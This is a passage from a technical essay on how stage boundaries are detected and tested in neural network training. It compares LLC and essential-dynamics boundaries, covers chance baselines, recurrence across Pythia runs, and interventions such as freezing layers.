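The best single cut falls after 3, but the best two cuts fall after 2 and 4, so the middle segment spans the position of the single cut. (Binary segmentation could also make its second cut in the first half.) An exact search returns the single cut with a penalty of 3 per cut, and the two cuts with a penalty of 1. Two researchers using the same data and method can therefore get boundaries that don't nest if they choose different penalties.

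In the series 0, 0, 1, 1, 10, 10, 11, 11, by contrast, the best single cut falls in the middle. The best two cuts keep it and add another, either between the 0s and 1s or between the 10s and 11s, and the best three include both additions. Exact search doesn't force the cuts to nest, so the nesting here comes from the data.

A single nested pair of divisions is still weak evidence of a hierarchy. The best segments of a long, steady ramp are roughly equal in length, so a division into nine refines a division into three, but not one into five, because nine is a multiple of three. A convincing hierarchy should keep its main boundaries across a range of stage counts.

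### The language model

The stages nest well in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. The LLC boundaries are at 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps, and the forms occur at 7,000 and 17,700. Each form is within 700 steps (a factor of 1.08) of its own LLC boundary, so the five LLC stages approximately refine the three ED stages.

This match is unlikely to be chance, although two forms are a small sample. If forms were equally likely to fall anywhere in log time between step 900 and the end of the run at step 50,000, both would land within a factor of 1.08 of an LLC boundary about once in 55 tries, because those windows cover 13% of the range. But the factor of 1.08 was fitted to the observed gaps. With a factor of 1.2, the windows cover 29% of the range, and both forms would match about once in 12 tries.

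Grouping the stages this way also fits what the model learns, although Hoogland and colleagues do not group them like this. Before 6,500 steps, the model learns which tokens tend to follow each other, first in pairs and then in longer sequences. Between 6,500 and 17,000 steps, it builds both parts of an induction circuit, the mechanism that continues repeated patterns. Attention heads that look at the previous token start to form before 8,500 steps, followed by the heads that use them to find earlier repetitions. An ED stage would then cover one broad kind of learning, which the LLC would divide into smaller stages.

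However, the groups are not completely separate. Near the start of the second LLC stage, thousands of steps before the first of these heads forms, the later heads begin to read from the part of the model's internal state that the earlier heads write to. The induction circuit therefore partly develops during the previous ED stage.

The nesting also depends on the LLC tolerance. The LLC rises during the first two stages, falls during the third and rises again during the last two. If it never changes direction within a stage, a tolerance of zero would leave only the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps. The form at 17,700 would then have no matching LLC boundary and would cross the one at 8,500. With a looser tolerance, the boundaries nest instead of crossing.

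Evidence that doesn't depend on the LLC gives good reason to accept the two boundaries that the looser tolerance adds. At about 900 steps, the model's predictions come closest to the frequencies of token pairs, and it starts to benefit from information about each token's position. By 17,000 steps, it has developed the heads that complete the induction circuit.

### The regression model

In the regression transformer, the LLC and the forms each give four boundaries, so the two divisions nest only if all four pairs match. Neither division refines the other under any tolerance that leaves the form boundary at 168,900 steps and the LLC boundary at 320,000 unmatched. Both of these boundaries come after the third pair, so the divisions cross, meaning that the form stage starting at 168,900 steps and the LLC stage ending at 320,000 overlap without either containing the other.

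Nesting can explain why one detector finds more boundaries than another, but not why their boundaries cross. When they cross, at least one detector has missed a change or reported a false one, or the two are responding to different events. Combining all the boundaries into a single finer division would not support the nesting view, because any two divisions, even random ones, can be combined this way.

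A more complete search for forms might remove the crossing. A form in the unsearched last stage, shortly after 320,000 steps, could pair with the last LLC boundary. ED would then have an extra boundary at 168,900 steps and could refine the LLC division, if we also accept the loose match between the first pair. But the LLC gave the finer division in the language model, so we would still have no general rule about which detector finds stages and which finds substages.

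The nine-stage LLC division offers another way to defend nesting. One of its extra boundaries, at 220,000 steps, is within a factor of 1.31 of the form at 168,900 steps. With that tolerance, three of the four forms match a boundary, and the form at 2,500 steps does not.

Three of the four forms match, but this is weak support because that many matches could easily occur by chance. There are eight LLC boundaries, each with a window that extends from the boundary divided by 1.31 to the boundary multiplied by 1.31. Allowing for overlaps, these windows cover about 61% of log time between 1,000 and 500,000 steps. Four forms placed at random in log time would produce 2.4 matches on average, and at least three matches about half the time. The relative overlap is only 0.36.

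Other tolerances lead to much the same conclusion:

| LLC boundaries | Matching factor | Share of log time covered | Forms matched | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (strict) | 1.2 | 21% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 8 (strict and relaxed) | 1.2 | 44% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 (strict and relaxed) | 1.31 | 61% | 3 | 2.4 |
| 8 (strict and relaxed) | 2.5 | 97% | 4 | 3.9 |

At a factor of 1.2, the four extra boundaries double the number of matches we would expect by chance but add no real ones. Matching all four forms requires a factor of 2.5, at which almost any set of forms would match.

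Hoogland and colleagues instead note that each of the four periods in which the output path circles a form falls inside a single LLC substage, and they take this as support for some of the substages. This is mild support at best, because four periods of the same lengths in log time, placed at random, would all avoid the LLC boundaries about one time in six.

The extra boundary at 23,000 steps has better evidence. It falls within the stage in which the model learns to use the examples in its input. Around that point, the model stops getting better at using the later examples but keeps improving on the early ones, so the boundary seems to mark a real substage.

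The curvature of the loss also changes at about this time. Hoogland and colleagues tracked two summaries of the Hessian, and both levelled off at around 20,000 and 120,000 steps. The strict LLC division has no boundary near 20,000, but the relaxed one has boundaries within a factor of 1.15 of both times. A match this close would happen by chance about 11% of the time. It is suggestive, but there are only two Hessian times and both are approximate.

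### Designing a fairer test

Researchers should choose the matching tolerance before they look at the boundaries, and it should be strict enough that a full match is unlikely to happen by chance. With eight LLC boundaries and a tolerance factor of 1.31, all four forms would match by chance 14% of the time, so even a perfect result would have been unconvincing. A factor of 1.14 would reduce that probability to about 1%.

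The chance level should also reflect how changes are spread over training. Placing boundaries at random in log time accounts for changes tending to come early, but ignores the spacing between them. A better baseline would come from keeping one detector's boundaries at their original spacing in log time and shifting them together along the run, moving any that pass the end back to the start. Counting the matches at every position would show how unusual the real alignment is.

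Each detector should search the whole run independently. Using different input data for the two signals would also reduce the risk of shared noise. Geerligs and colleagues similarly compared separate groups of viewers.

Finally, the search method should be able to produce divisions that don't nest, as an exact search at each stage count can. If coarse and fine stages are real, the main boundaries should stay in place as the count rises, and the finer division of one signal should include the boundaries of the coarser division of the other at several counts.

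## Whether extra stages recur across runs and respond to intervention

Most of the evidence so far comes from dividing a single run in different ways, but repeating the training gives another kind of evidence. A real extra stage should recur in new runs, coincide with a change in the network's behaviour or structure that the detector didn't use, and move or vanish when researchers alter its cause. A false stage can also recur quite easily, so the other two tests matter more.

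### Repeating the small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained each of their two models five times, changing the starting weights and the order of the training data each time. In all five regression runs, the LLC curve gave the same five stages.

The repeated runs are most useful for the last stage, in which the LLC rises by only 3.6 in the main run. Repeated estimates for the same checkpoint have a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the rise in a single run could be noise. But the LLC rises in all five runs, which would happen only about once in 32 tries if noise made rises and falls equally likely. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in behaviour or structure during this stage, so we don't know what the network learns in it, if anything.

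By contrast, behaviour supports some of the four extra boundaries that appear with a looser tolerance, but Hoogland and colleagues reported these boundaries for only one of the five runs. Between about 4,000 and 23,000 steps in that run, the model gets better at handling unusually large inputs. From then until about 80,000 steps, its predictions for the most extreme inputs move towards what it would predict without any examples. Two of the extra boundaries are at 23,000 and 80,000 steps. Looking for all four in the other runs would require no new training, because the LLC curves already exist.

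In the language model, all five runs had the first four stages, but in three of them the LLC also split the last stage. The same method gives different counts for runs that differ only in their random seed. Five runs are too few to tell whether the extra split is typical, since three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The LLC estimates are also noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the extra split.

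A change can also recur in another model when the number of boundaries differs, so comparing only the counts would miss it. Hoogland and colleagues trained a smaller language model with one layer instead of two. At step 900, both models went through the same changes in their use of token pairs and position. These changes mark the first LLC boundary in the larger model but the second in the smaller one, where the LLC had already peaked at about step 400. The researchers did not investigate that earlier peak closely.

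### Phases shared by many language models

Both of these models learn simple word statistics before longer patterns, and this order recurs in a much wider range of models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Besides transformers, they included two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to about 78,000 words in context, and compared it with three simple heuristics:

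- the word's frequency in a large body of text
- its 5-gram probability, which reflects how often it follows the four words before it
- the similarity in meaning between the word and its context

They then fitted a linear regression to predict a model's log-probabilities from all three, and followed the coefficients over training. In the first phase, the coefficient for frequency rose sharply to a peak. In the second, it fell while the coefficient for 5-gram probability rose. In the third, the coefficients began to level off. Every model went through these phases, and the curves were nearly identical across random seeds. The timing varied between models, and larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than smaller ones.

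This is strong evidence that language models rely on frequency first and on longer context later. The heuristics come from counts and word meanings outside the network, so the peak in the frequency coefficient has a clear interpretation, unlike a bend in a PCA plot.

It is weaker evidence that there are exactly three phases. The first boundary is a peak, but the second is where the curves' fall slows, so its position depends on the threshold chosen. For example, the curve te^(−t) peaks at t = 1 and falls fastest at t = 2. The third phase begins at t = 3.7 if the threshold is half the fastest rate of fall, and at t = 5.9 if it is a tenth. Any smooth curve that rises, falls and levels off would give three phases, even if nothing happened at the second boundary.

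Other signals in the same study would give different counts. Michaelov and colleagues also measured how closely the models' predictions matched word sequences of each length from one to five, and found that the match peaked later for longer sequences. Placing a boundary at every peak might give as many as six stages, and adding sequences of six and seven words might reveal more.

The coefficient for similarity in meaning also dips slightly near the start of the second phase. The dip is clearer when similarity is measured with word representations trained on Wikipedia, and smaller or absent with representations trained on general web text. A rule that places boundaries at dips could therefore detect an extra stage in many models with the Wikipedia-based measure but not with the other.

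### Fifty runs with five states each

False stages can recur across runs because every run goes through the same analysis. For instance, the false turn in a PCA plot of a random walk comes halfway through every walk. Runs with the same training settings can also change at the same point in training for reasons that have little to do with what they learn.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 runs of Pythia models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes. They measured how much the models' internal representation of linguistic information shifted between checkpoints. The shift was largest around step 2,000, when the learning rate reached its maximum, and then declined roughly in line with it. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language models at a constant learning rate, so a schedule cannot explain the boundaries those runs share. It might contribute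 in their regression runs, where the learning rate rose for the first half of training and then fell.

van der Wal and colleagues also fitted a hidden Markov model to the weight statistics of each size. They used five states for every size so that they could compare them, having found that five was close to the best number by BIC. This means the study can test whether boundaries recur, but not how many there are. The table gives the average step of each boundary in thousands, with the spread across seeds. It leaves out two unusual runs of the largest model.

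| Parameters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The boundaries recur closely in the four smaller sizes, but a steady drift in the weights could produce much the same result. The runs last 143,000 steps, so in the smallest models the four stages after the first last about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. Cutting a steady drift into four equal pieces would also give stages of about equal length, and the cuts would recur this closely if the runs agreed to within 2% or 3% of the total drift. In the 70-million-parameter models, the later stages get steadily longer, as they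 would if the drift slowed down. Equal lengths don't prove that the weights only drifted, but the agreement between seeds isn't evidence against it.

One check that needs little compute is to repeat the analysis without the later checkpoints. If we analyse only the first 600 steps of a 1,000-step random walk, the false turn moves from step 500 to step 300. Similarly, a model with five states would divide the first half of a steady drift into five shorter pieces. But an abrupt change at step 38,000 should keep its boundary whether or not the analysis includes later checkpoints. This check suits methods that analyse a whole run at once. The LLC would pass it almost automatically, since each estimate uses only one checkpoint.

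The boundaries in the Pythia runs also have little support from other measurements. The amount of linguistic information in the models' internal states grew quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off, but at every model size, at least three of the four boundaries come later.

van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. In the four smaller sizes, these numbers explained 75%, 64%, 41% and 3% of the variance, or 46% on average. That is about what chance would give. The five numbers have a fixed total, so they amount to four independent predictors, and four predictors unrelated to accuracy would on average explain 44% of the variance across ten runs.

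The two unusual runs of the largest model are the best evidence that the states reflect something real. Both had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. In the hidden Markov model, they entered the third state early, skipped the fourth, and later returned to an earlier state. The hidden Markov model used only weight statistics, so the loss and accuracy are separate evidence that these runs went differently. Both runs also left the usual sequence of states well before their accuracy fell. These results support the distinction between normal and failing runs, but they don't show that a normal run has five stages.

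The normal runs vary too little. If every run develops a certain mechanism and changes state at step 5,000, we cannot tell whether the two are connected. Van der Wal and colleagues make this point about the early boundaries and suggest that researchers may need to intervene in training.

### A puzzle with known parts

Interventions are easier to interpret when researchers know what the network has to learn. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on puzzles from a game called Alchemy. Each puzzle has eight stones at the corners of an imaginary cube, and a potion turns a stone into one at a neighboring corner. The stones and the potions' effects change from puzzle to puzzle, so the network has to infer them from examples in its input.

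In one task, the examples left out a pair of potions with opposite effects, and the network had to predict what one of them would do. Without that pair, the remaining examples connect the stones only within two separate groups of four. The missing potion always leads to the other group. Saha and colleagues could therefore split the network's accuracy into three parts:

P(correct stone) = P(one of the eight stones) × P(correct group, given one of the eight) × P(correct stone, given the correct group)

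A network that has learned only to choose one of the eight stones has an accuracy of 1 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5%.

The network learned this first part between about epochs 20 and 100. It then learned to find the correct stone within a group (epochs 100 to 240), and finally to choose the correct group (epochs 220 to 320). The order is surprising, because choosing a group seems easier than choosing a stone. Saha and colleagues attribute it to each stone's reward, a number that helps the network identify neighbouring stones. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in its own group, so guessing among neighbours leads to the wrong group more often than not.

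They tested this explanation by hiding the reward of the stone in the question, leaving the training unchanged. At the same checkpoints, the network did better at choosing the group than at choosing the stone within it, which reversed the order of the last two stages. This supports their explanation and shows that the order of stages can depend on the inputs used to measure them, even when the weights are identical.

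In a second task, the examples showed only sequences of several potions, and the network had to predict the effect of a single potion. Longer sequences had little effect on how soon the network learned to choose one of the eight stones, but they delayed the next stage. Between these stages, accuracy stayed at 12.5% for many epochs. Saha and colleagues looked for hidden stages in this plateau, such as a period when the network narrowed its answer to a few candidates. They found none, because the other measures rose together with the next known stage.

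This negative result is useful because a slightly earlier rise in one of those measures could easily have been reported as an extra stage. But the network could still have been changing internally without giving better answers, much as attention grew during the plateau in Gopalani and Hu's study. The selection of runs was also favourable, because for each of three random seeds Saha and colleagues analysed the one that converged earliest.

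Puzzles like these would be a good way to compare detectors. Researchers could give people the LLC curve and the path of the outputs without the three accuracy measures, ask them to mark the stage boundaries, and check those boundaries against what the network had learned. A plateau without known stages would be especially useful for measuring how often each detector reports a false stage.

### Freezing part of the network

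Saha and colleagues also intervened in training by freezing either the token embeddings (the network's first representation of its input) or one of its four layers from a chosen epoch onwards, while everything else continued to learn. They then measured how long after the first stage the network reached a later one. They found that each layer had periods when freezing it delayed the later stages and sometimes prevented them.

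The delays show that the later stages depend on continued learning in particular layers at particular times. They are better evidence of causation than two curves rising in sequence, but they do not show that a boundary separates the stages, because an intervention can also delay the end of a single continuous change.

In the deep linear network, for example, with the same starting values as before, the network learns half of a mode of strength 10 by t = 0.46 and 90% of it by t = 0.57. Halving the learning rate at t = 0.46 delays the 90% milestone to t = 0.68 and leaves the 50% milestone in place, even though the network learns only one mode and never pauses.

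A more demanding test is to find one intervention that affects only the first change and another that affects only the second. This would show that the changes are separable, but not that there is a boundary between them. In the network with modes of strength 10 and 9.5, we could remove either mode from the data and the network would learn the other at the usual time, yet there is no pause between them when both are present. To support a boundary, an intervention should also change the pause. For example, delaying the second change should lengthen it.

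Hoogland and colleagues leave tests of causation to future work, but their regression transformer would be a good model to test. During the third and fourth stages, many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal values, shrink to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest this partly explains why the LLC falls, since the output then no longer depends on many other weights. The shrinkage spreads to earlier normalisation layers during the fourth stage, which also contains one of the extra boundaries, at 220,000 steps.

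Researchers could repeat the run with the weights in those earlier layers frozen from step 126,000, when the fourth stage begins. If the spreading shrinkage causes the extra boundary, that boundary should disappear and the one at step 126,000 should remain. A second run that freezes an equal number of unrelated weights would show whether freezing other parts of the network has the same effect.
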